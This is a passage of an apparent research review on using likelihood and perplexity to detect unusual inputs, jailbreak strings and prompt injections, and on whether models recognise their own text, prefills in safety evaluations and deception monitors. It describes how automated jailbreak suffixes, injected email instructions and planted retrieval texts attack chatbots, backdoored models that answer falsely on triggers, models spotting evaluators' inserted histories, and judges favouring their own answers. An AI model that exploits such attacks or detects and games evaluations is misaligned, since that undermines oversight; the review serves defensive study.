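Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.1 bits per number makes a typical image of a house number about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical new photograph of an animal or vehicle. The same thing happened with three different types of model, and averaging five models didn't help. However, a model trained on house numbers gave the photographs of animals and vehicles a lower likelihood. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood of all.

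Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside of" the other collection. The average color values are about the same in both, but the house numbers vary less. Suppose the training values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curve is highest in the middle, so values with the same average but a standard deviation of only 1 have a surprisal about 0.7 bits lower, on average, than the training values. Making images grayer raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. The derivation is an approximation for one simplified type of model, so it may not fully explain the effect in other types.

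The closest equivalent in language is predictable text, such as a list that counts upward.

### Subtracting the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that much of an image's likelihood comes from its background. In the clothing and digit images, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. They found a similar problem with bacterial DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C. Their correction has three steps:

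1. Train a model on the normal data.
2. Train a second model of the same design on copies of that data with some positions, often 10 to 20%, replaced at random. This destroys much of the specific structure but keeps general statistics such as the amount of black.
3. Subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's. A low result is evidence that the input is unusual.

This raised the AUC from 0.091 to 0.996 for distinguishing clothing from digits, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for distinguishing animals and vehicles from house numbers.

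The DNA test was more realistic, and the gain was smaller. The normal sequences came from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the unusual ones came from classes discovered after 2016. The AUC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate was still 47%, down from 66%. New bacteria closely related to the known ones were harder to detect, so the image results may be largely due to how different the two image collections were.

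Ren and colleagues suggest that text also has a background, made up of common words such as "the" and "of", but they didn't test the method on text. The method should cancel some of what makes formulaic text easy to predict. Its effect on the Constitution is less clear. If the second model also learned the text from its many corrupted copies, the two likelihoods would partly cancel and the text might look unusual. If it didn't, the text would look extremely normal. Either way, the result depends on what the second model memorized, not on whether the Constitution belongs in a medical record. As with any reference score, text that the first model wrote would also tend to look normal, because on average it fits that model best.

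### Why a perfect model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not make likelihood a reliable way to flag unusual inputs. For continuous data, a likelihood is a density, meaning a probability per unit on some scale, and changing the scale can change which inputs look improbable.

For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 meters, and every length is equally common. Measured by length, all the cubes have the same probability density. Measured by volume, the largest cubes have a quarter of the density of the smallest, because the same small range of lengths covers a wider range of volumes when the cubes are larger. Measured by how many fit along a meter of wall, the smallest have a quarter of the density of the largest. So even if a detector had an exact model of the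 factory's output, it could flag the largest cubes, the smallest or none, depending only on the choice of measurement.

Le Lan and Dinh prove the stronger result that a reversible change of scale can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also construct an image of mostly near-black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels are all nearly the same color, so their density is as high as that of the near-black ones, which cover many shades. A density test picks out one shade of dark gray as anomalous, while most people would pick out the white pixels.

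Other researchers blame imperfect models. If normal data never includes anything like a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero, and the problem would disappear. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two kinds of image overlap. The assumption of no overlap is even harder to defend for a chatbot's prompts, since normal traffic surely includes some harmful requests.

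The proof doesn't apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete and relabeling them doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar choice remains about which inputs to count as the same. Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages to a company asks to move a meeting, each in different words, and 1 in 100,000 is an exact copy of the same scam letter. The scam letter is 100 times rarer than requests to move a meeting, but its exact text is far more probable than that of any one request. A filter that flags the least likely messages would therefore flag the requests before the scam letter, even with a perfect model of the company's mail.

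Le Lan and Dinh prefer ratios such as the one from Ren and colleagues, which don't depend on the scale and make the comparison explicit. But someone still has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing in advance what the anomalies will look like.

### Inputs that are too likely

The rule can also fail because the most likely input is often not a typical one. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The likeliest sequence of 100 flips is all heads, since heads is the likelier result on every flip. Its surprisal is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits per flip. The entropy is much higher:

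−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per flip

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 100 heads in a row is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences and only one with all heads, so the chance of getting exactly 90 heads is about 13%, while the chance of all heads is about 1 in 38,000. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row should suspect a different coin, but a rule that flags only improbable sequences would never flag this one, because it is the most probable single sequence.

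In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per flip is close to the entropy. With enough flips, the coin nearly always produces a sequence in this set. In this example, about 94% of the sequences it produces have between 85 and 95 heads, which corresponds to 0.31 to 0.63 bits per flip. A two-sided test that accepts this range would flag a sequence of all heads as too likely and one with 70 heads as too unlikely.

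Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, present a typicality test for image models. They estimate the model's entropy as the average surprisal of the training images, then flag a batch of new images if its average surprisal is too far above or below that estimate. To set the cutoff, they repeatedly draw batches from normal images kept out of training and measure how far those batches stray from the estimate by chance.

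With the model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of normal batches. But the test can't detect unusual inputs when their likelihoods have the same distribution as those of normal inputs. Another type of model, trained on clothing, gave pictures of printed letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as new pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images in each. Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies to this test, because a suitable change of scale makes every point equally dense and therefore typical.

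A two-sided test of a text's perplexity could be fairly sensitive, because it averages over many tokens. It would catch a list that counts upward, a heavily memorized speech and much of the text that a model writes at a low temperature, all of which a one-sided filter passes. But it couldn't distinguish between them, because a surprisal of half the usual value is the same distance from the entropy whether the model memorized the text or generated it. Text that a model samples at temperature 1 would usually pass, because such samples make up the model's typical set.

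### Perplexity filters on prompts

Filters on chatbot prompts have mostly used the one-sided rule. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. In 2023, researchers published a program that searches for strings of characters that jailbreak a chatbot when added to a harmful request. The strings mostly look like gibberish, so they have very high perplexity.

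In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 attack prompts made with this program. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, formulas, misspellings or languages other than English.

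Since the machine-made attacks were long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier that uses both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

Short prompts cause false positives because a single odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo leaves the meaning unchanged but raises the perplexity above 1,000, about the best cutoff Alon and Kamfonas found when using perplexity alone.

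Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a similar filter with five chat models. They set the cutoff at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore let through all of those requests in their original form, but it caught practically all of the added strings. The attacks became much less effective when the search program also had to keep perplexity low.

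The filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary prompts, averaged over the five models. A second version, which checks ten tokens at a time to catch short odd passages in long prompts, flagged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contained an attack string and the first version caught every one, only about 1 in 64 of its flags would be correct. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject so many ordinary prompts and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

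Later work mostly supports that limited role. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined a different automated attack with Qwen2.5, a newer model. The attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples, and their perplexities already varied so much that any cutoff would have produced many errors. Although the sample is small, the paper agrees with Jain and colleagues that a perplexity filter could be useful alongside other defenses but isn't practical alone.

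The choice of scoring model also matters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so a cutoff chosen for one model can't simply be reused with another. La Cava and Tagarelli's detector of machine-written text did worse on multilingual text when they replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2, which they attribute to GPT-2's weaker and less stable predictions outside English. A prompt filter built on such a model would probably flag many harmless non-English prompts.

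*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token in a prompt, taking its neighbors into account, to find the suspicious part. Machine-made attack tokens tend to appear in unbroken runs, so an isolated typo should count for less. This could reduce false positives, but the method still looks for improbable tokens, so it would be of little use against fluent attacks.

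Fluent text can come from a language model as easily as from a person. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested whether perplexity could identify misleading texts planted in a database that a chatbot searches for answers. GPT-4 had written part of each text, and their perplexity was not significantly higher than that of the genuine texts. (The paper names only a tokenizer as the source of its perplexities, and a tokenizer doesn't assign probabilities, so it is unclear which model did the scoring.)

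Many current systems also read emails and web pages on a user's behalf, which gives attackers another way in. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of such attacks and of several defenses, including a perplexity filter. The researchers found that many defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacks were adapted to them, and they recommend several layers of protection. In their example, a user asks Gemini to summarize unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. A request to forward emails can be ordinary English. This one is an attack because it came from a stranger's email and not from the user, and the perplexity of the words doesn't depend on who is entitled to give the instruction.

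## Whether models recognize their own output

A chatbot's context can contain the user's messages, web pages and the chatbot's own earlier answers in one sequence of tokens. A perplexity score can't show which of the unsurprising passages the model wrote and which are just familiar text. The model itself might be able to tell them apart, because it computes thousands of activations for every token, not just one score.

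A standard language model computes the same activations for a sequence of tokens whether it sampled them itself or someone pasted them in, and it has no separate record of having written anything. It can only assess whether a text fits what it would have written in that context, so it can't distinguish its own output from pasted text that matches exactly what it would have written.

### Lower entropy on the model's own text

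Text that a model produced in the current context is on-policy, and all other text is off-policy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that a model recognizes its own output by measuring the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. They report that entropy is three to four times lower for on-policy text than for off-policy text.

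The difference looks even larger for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its median entropy was 0.02 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms) on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. These values are equivalent to choosing among 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens. But the texts also differed in type and formatting, since the chat answers had the usual markers around each turn and the miscellaneous web pages had none.

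A fairer comparison used five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee, and then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers were easier to continue, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that set. For models of about 70 billion parameters, the gap between a model's own answers and the others' was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, much smaller than the gap between chat and web text. Models of about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no gap.

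The base version of Llama, from before its chat training, also showed no gap on these answers. That is weak evidence by itself, because the base model hadn't written any of them. The results for OLMo-3 32B are more informative. Its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, and G. and Lindsey tested each checkpoint on text that it had generated:

| Training stage | Entropy on own text, compared with other models' text |
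|---|---|
| Base model | About the same |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower everywhere |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

The answers used in the two middle stages don't have to come from the model itself, so a model can apparently acquire the effect without training on its own output. The effect also depends partly on the model's persona. When Llama wrote text as one persona and processed it as another, its entropy was higher than when the personas matched. Its entropy was lowest when both personas were the default assistant.

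Whether this counts as recognition is debatable, because a model could become more confident without representing authorship at all. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to something simpler, which is that unsurprising input makes a model more confident about what comes next. They fixed a context, added one token of varying likelihood, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. If H is the entropy before the added token, S is that token's surprisal and H′ is the entropy afterward, the results roughly fit a straight line:

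(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

A token with more surprisal than expected raises the model's entropy, and one with less lowers it. The slope a was similar in chat and on web text, but the intercept β was strongly negative in chat and near zero on web text. So in chat, entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

G. and Lindsey also found directions in Llama's activations that track the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing activations toward high surprisal raised the output's entropy, and pushing them toward low surprisal reduced it. This is good evidence that the model computes and uses a surprise signal, although they don't claim that this signal explains the whole gap.

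### The missing test on memorized text

G. and Lindsey ask how a model distinguishes on-policy text from memorized data, which also produces low entropy. None of their experiments, including those in the appendices, tests this directly. They compare a model's own text with other models' answers and with ordinary web text, but never with passages chosen because the model had memorized them. They also leave open how a model determines whether text is on-policy.

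Surprise alone probably can't separate familiar text from the model's own output. If someone pasted a speech the model had memorized into the assistant's turn, nearly all its tokens would be unsurprising, and the model's entropy should fall much as it does on its own answers. In the comparison of surprisal and entropy, the invented example of a memorized passage had an average entropy of 0.056 nats, far closer to Llama's 0.02 on its own chat than to its 1.74 on web text.

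One control experiment suggests that Llama's activations might contain more information than likelihood does. G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format the same but replaced the assistant's turns with turns by a small Qwen model. The directions that tracked surprisal and entropy in Llama's activations for Qwen's text were nearly at right angles to those for Llama's own text, even at equal values of surprisal and entropy. Llama therefore seems to process its own text differently in a way that the amount of surprise doesn't capture.

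One could test this directly by pasting well-known passages with the same average surprisal as the model's own answers into the assistant's turn, then checking which set of directions the activations follow. The result would depend heavily on the user's question. The US Constitution would be an odd answer to a question about coffee, regardless of who wrote it. But if the user had asked for the Constitution, a pasted copy would be identical to the model's own recitation, so no test of the activations could separate them.

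### How a model reports inserted text

A prefill is text that someone inserts into a model's answer or earlier turns as if the model had written it. G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts to study whether a model can report a prefill. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), while the other specifies it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting").

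In the chat version of Llama, the topic of an answer is usually fixed before the first word. In 50 answers to the same open prompt, its most common topic appeared much more often than the base model's did. Starting its answer with "Haggis is" would therefore usually conflict with the topic it was going to write about. In all eight pairs, the rest of the answer had higher entropy when such an opening followed the open prompt than when it followed the specific prompt. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because its topic was not yet fixed and the opening narrowed it down.

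G. and Lindsey then told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer the question and then give a verdict on whether they had. To find out what the verdict depended on, they used a technique known as patching. They left the words of the conversation alone but replaced the stored activations for the user's prompt, which the model consults as it writes, with those from the other prompt in the pair. They did this in two ways:

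1. The model answered the open prompt freely, for example by describing pizza. They replaced the stored activations with those from the haggis prompt. This produced a false report of a prefill in all eight pairs, at least for some choices of when to make the change.
2. They inserted the beginning of an answer about haggis after the open prompt. In the five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Replacing the activations with those from the haggis prompt reduced it to below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

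The verdict thus depends on comparing the topic stored at the prompt with the topic of the answer. The change worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report.

They also split the effect of the patch into the part along the surprise and entropy directions and the remainder. The part along those directions didn't change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. The explicit report therefore doesn't depend on the surprise signal they had found earlier. A comparison with the intended topic could reject a memorized text, such as a famous speech, that a likelihood test would accept. But the evidence comes from one model and a few simple topics, and a memorized passage on the intended topic might still pass.

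Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. He asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. When he added the activation pattern for "bread" to its processing of the earlier sentence, it more often called the answer intentional. Adding the pattern after the forced answer didn't have a similar effect.

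### Prefills in safety evaluations

Evaluators use prefills to put a model in situations it rarely gets into by itself. For example, they might insert a history in which the model has begun to copy its own weights to another server, and check whether it continues. A model that detects the insertion might stop for that reason alone, and the evaluators would then overestimate how likely it is to stop after starting such a plan itself.

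Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models detect prefills. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text in favor of the other option and asked the model whether all of its previous text was its own. In a variant, the model that wrote the insertions first saw five of the tested model's real answers to imitate. These are the shares of insertions that Claude Opus 4.5 detected:

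| Place of the insertion | Standard insertion | Insertion that imitates real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 34% | 6% |
| Beginning of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 0% |

With the standard question, the model never flagged its own unaltered text. The 9% to 35% range underestimates what the model can do, since it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning with the most effective prompting.

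Much of this detection seems to come from style and format. When another model reworded the insertions without changing their argument, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 detected them rose almost fivefold. When the insertions were in its reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned structural oddities, mainly a visible tag around the reasoning that it rarely produces for casual questions. An evaluator could remove these cues, and the results in the right-hand column suggest that this would help.

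Some cues are hard for evaluators to see. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a program for running evaluations, had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's saved messages when reloading them. Inspect's transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but Claude Opus 4.5 received them, and its answers sometimes cited them as a reason that the messages weren't its own. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate, apparently the share of transcripts it labeled as not its own, was 34% with the tags and 10% without. On coding transcripts, the rate was slightly lower with the tags.

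Some models were also more likely to claim authorship of successful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process" behind a coding solution that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced. A correct answer about authorship can therefore reflect how the model rates the quality of the work.

In a test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted histories of serious misbehavior. This shows that such evaluations may have a problem, but not how large it is. The researchers had no histories in which the model had misbehaved on its own, so they couldn't tell how often it would disown those.

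A refusal to continue doesn't prove that the model detected anything, either. On questions about ethics and AI safety, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 87% of cases when the insertion was in its reasoning. Its accuracy at identifying insertions there, averaged over altered and unaltered text, was only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It treated the inserted text as a leading question or as its own mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection separately from the model's behavior after a prefill. (The distinction between on-policy and off-policy text also matters when researchers train lie detectors.)

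### Recognizing a text without its context

A model given only a finished text has no stored intention to compare it with. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, about 100 and 500 words. Each model then tried to identify the author of every text from a list of the ten. Accuracy was 10.3% for one length and 10.9% for the other, while random guessing would give 10%.

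The models did no better when asked only whether they had written a text. Their average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, while always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When choosing the author from a list, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their guesses on the longer texts, and only four of the ten models ever named themselves. They seemed to associate good writing with those two families.

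Ignorance of model names can explain part of the failure. In its reasoning, for instance, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. That ignorance can't explain the poor results on the yes-or-no question, which doesn't require a name. Bai and colleagues mention that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship, which would hide any ability to recognize their own output.

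*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) still describes the question as contested, because Panickssery and colleagues had earlier reported recognition above chance. The tests also differ in what the model has to compare. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a model continues the first 128 characters of a text and must then tell its own continuation from the human original. If the original is famous, a model that picks the continuation it finds more likely might mistake the human original for its own, unless the two are the same.

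Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared perplexity with a classifier that uses a model's activations. Four models wrote summaries of one or two sentences for BBC news articles, and the task was to tell each model's summaries from the human ones. The table gives the AUCs:

| Model | Perplexity, with the prompt and article | Perplexity, summary alone | Activations, summary alone |
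|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.997 | 0.323 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 | 0.479 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.971 | 0.523 | 0.986 |

Perplexity identified the model's own summaries almost perfectly when the article was included as context. Without the article, perplexity was close to useless for the Llama models, and Ministral usually assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. This is the capybara problem again, because a summary's details are predictable from the article but surprising without it.

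Ardoin and colleagues suspect that Ministral did even worse because it had trained on some of the human summaries. If so, their familiarity made them look more like the model's writing than its own summaries did. But a single exposure to a text usually lowers its loss very little, and the human summaries didn't cause this problem when the article was present. Ministral's summaries were also the longest, averaging 44 tokens compared with 26 for the human ones, so they may have contained more details that are hard to predict without the article. Repeating the test on articles from after the model's training cutoff would help decide between these explanations.

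The activation classifier did far better, but it only had to distinguish a model's text from human text. A classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and summaries was also 98.7% accurate at telling Ministral's summaries from human ones, so it had mostly learned to recognize machine writing in general. The classifier trained on Ministral was more specific, and was 77% to 81% accurate on the Llama models' summaries. Both classifiers are separate programs that researchers trained on labeled examples. Their success shows that the activations contain information about who wrote a text, but not that the model uses this information when asked.

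### Self-preference in AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that such judges can distinguish their own text from text by people and other models, and that they favor their own. This suggests that a judge might prefer its own answer because it recognizes it. But a judge could also prefer its own answers because they are better, so measuring the bias requires an independent opinion of the answers' quality.

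Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They define the bias as the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people preferred that one)

For GPT-4, the first rate was 0.945 and the second was 0.425, so the bias was 0.520. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 still chose its own more than half the time. Three of the eight judges had slightly negative scores, so they tended to underrate their own answers.

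Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether low perplexity could explain the bias. They measured each answer's perplexity under the judge and grouped the pairs of answers by the difference. Four of the six open models favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. These four also treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same when the difference in perplexity was similar. A judge might therefore favor its own writing without recognizing it, because that writing tends to have low perplexity.

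The perplexity test couldn't include GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its probabilities weren't available. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models, which also favored low perplexity more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers. Nobody varied perplexity while keeping the rest of an answer fixed, so the preference for low perplexity may partly reflect some other property of the answers. In one example, people preferred a plain list of blue items, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which said it couldn't see the user's surroundings before listing items. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies.

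Later work also suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favored English over Chinese when the perplexities were equal. Because the study was about bias between languages, it doesn't show how much perplexity contributes to self-preference.

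Bai and colleagues conclude from their near-chance results that self-recognition is not the main cause of self-preference. They suggest that familiar style is a more plausible cause, which fits the perplexity explanation. However, Khullar and colleagues (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that models rate an action more favorably when the context implies that they took it than when it comes from elsewhere. More familiar wording can't explain this difference, because the action is identical in both cases.

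A model's explicit judgments of authorship may depend on something other than likelihood. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that perplexity poorly predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would claim a text as its own. They also identified a direction in its activations that could make it claim or disown a text. G. and Lindsey suggest that both findings could be right, because in their own experiments the effect on entropy and the explicit reports relied on different mechanisms. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the reports they studied were about prefills in a conversation and came from a much larger model.

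If low perplexity drives a judge's preferences, the judge should also overrate answers that recite memorized text, even when a person or another model supplied them. None of these studies tested this. Wataoka and colleagues propose using several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds an answer especially predictable. This could reduce each judge's preference for its own style, but it would help less with a famous passage that all the judges had memorized.

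## Likelihood signals in monitoring for deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of deception that a monitor can apply to a transcript. It requires someone who would be misled, a materially false belief that the response would create or preserve, and evidence that the model is deliberately misleading them. Honest mistakes don't qualify, nor do conspiracy theories that the model quotes to refute them. Individually true statements can qualify if the model selects them to give a false impression.

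Likelihood doesn't directly measure deception, but it can affect monitoring in three ways. Some monitors treat low confidence in an answer as a sign of lying. Others compare a model with an earlier version and treat output that was improbable under the earlier version as a sign of changed behavior. Others use a model's activations to detect whether the model represents a statement as true, and their results may partly track the statement's likelihood under the model.

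### Low confidence as a sign of lying

A high probability for a token doesn't mean that the resulting claim is likely to be true. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false, but a model may predict it easily because it is familiar. The correct population of a small village may be very hard to predict. A wrong answer also becomes the likely continuation if the user asks for one.

Asad and colleagues tested several measures of confidence on three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Two of their benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, put models in situations with a motive to mislead, such as writing an advertisement for counterfeit goods. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labeled each answer as deceptive or not after reading it and the reasoning behind it. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

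The measure closest to perplexity is the average probability of the tokens that the model sampled:

token confidence = (1/T) × Σ p(token i | tokens before i)

T is the number of tokens in the response, including the reasoning. The researchers also had the model rate how likely its answer was to be factually correct, on a ten-step scale, which they call reported belief. For a third measure, P(True), they showed the question and answer to the model again in a fresh context and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True" as a verdict. The table gives the AUCs for detecting deceptive responses when the instructions did not ask for a false answer:

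| Model and benchmark | Low token confidence | Low P(True) | Low reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.608 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.643 | 0.716 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.737 | 0.642 | 0.825 |

Token confidence was a weak signal for both models, and asking whether the answer was true worked much better. GPT-OSS was an exception on DeceptionBench, where token confidence had an AUC of 0.754 and reported belief had only 0.600, but GPT-OSS gave just 33 deceptive responses there. In a third set of scenarios, explicit instructions to answer incorrectly lowered token confidence in GPT-OSS and GLM but slightly raised it in Qwen.

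The signal is weak partly because it is averaged over the whole response. Qwen's responses on DeceptionBench averaged about 540 tokens. If the lie in such a response is a single word with a probability of 0.01, where the truth would have had 0.9, it lowers the average token probability by only 0.0016. Once the false word is in the context, the sentences that elaborate on it may be as predictable as honest ones.

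Reported belief can also be hard to interpret. When Qwen was asked to describe a counterfeit luxury product so that customers would think it authentic, it proposed a marketing strategy and rated it "almost certainly incorrect". A strategy isn't true or false, so the rating may reflect some other sense of wrong, perhaps an ethical one. Such a rating could still be useful to a monitor, but it wouldn't be evidence of the model's factual beliefs.

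The same study shows that low token confidence can reveal falsehoods that aren't deceptive. It used models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. These models' reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct, and GPT-5-Nano labeled only 11% to 25% of the false answers as deceptive. In five of the six models, low token confidence still separated false answers from correct ones, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.98.

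For the sixth model, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, the AUC was 0.45 for token confidence and 0.53 for reported belief. The model rated its false answers as 87% likely to be correct, on average. Training apparently made the false answers as natural for this model as the true ones, so a monitor that looks for doubt would find none.

Uncertainty can also make an honest model appear to lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) looked for lies by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and checking whether the answers conflicted. Even without pressure, a model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will contradict itself in half of such pairs, and one that gives the same answer 95% of the time will contradict itself in about 10%. When the researchers had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information, about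 a quarter of the labels changed. They suspect that some of the apparent flattery, where a model switched to the user's opinion, came from low confidence and not from an intention to mislead.

### Truth probes and plain probability

A truth probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. If the true statements in its training set are also the more familiar ones, the probe can succeed by tracking likelihood. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that high accuracy on new statements can't rule out that a probe has learned something that merely correlates with truth.

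Early results were mixed. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that models represent truth consistently across tasks, while Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier type of probe failed on negated versions of its own training statements. Negation is a useful check on likelihood because it reverses the truth of a sentence while keeping nearly all its words. For example, "Paris is not in Germany" is true, but people seldom have a reason to write it.

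A probe may fail this check for reasons other than tracking likelihood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a general signal for truth with one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two.

A more direct control uses statements whose familiarity doesn't match their truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes falsehoods that people widely believed in some past era. In the model's activations, the direction that separates these from falsehoods nobody believed at the time is almost perpendicular to the direction that separates true statements from false ones. So the model doesn't seem to represent "widely believed" and "true" as the same thing. The paper still lists likelihood as a possible confound. This caveat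 is reasonable because a falsehood that was popular centuries ago may not be very likely under a model trained mostly on modern text.

Haller and colleagues measured how well probes separate true from false statements as the wording becomes less familiar. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or reordering the words to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version. On the simplest dataset, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96 with the original wording, and the AUC fell as the average perplexity of the statements rose. The same pattern appeared in all four model families.

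For the OLMo models, statements with higher perplexity had fewer matching phrases in the training data. AUC also fell on questions the model answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the drop. But typos and odd word order can make a sentence harder to understand as well as less familiar, and the experiment doesn't fully separate these effects.

These results show that the probes work best on familiar wording, so a monitor built on one would probably be least reliable for unfamiliar truths or for common facts stated in unusual words. They don't show that the probes measure likelihood, because each AUC compares true and false statements that were altered in the same way.

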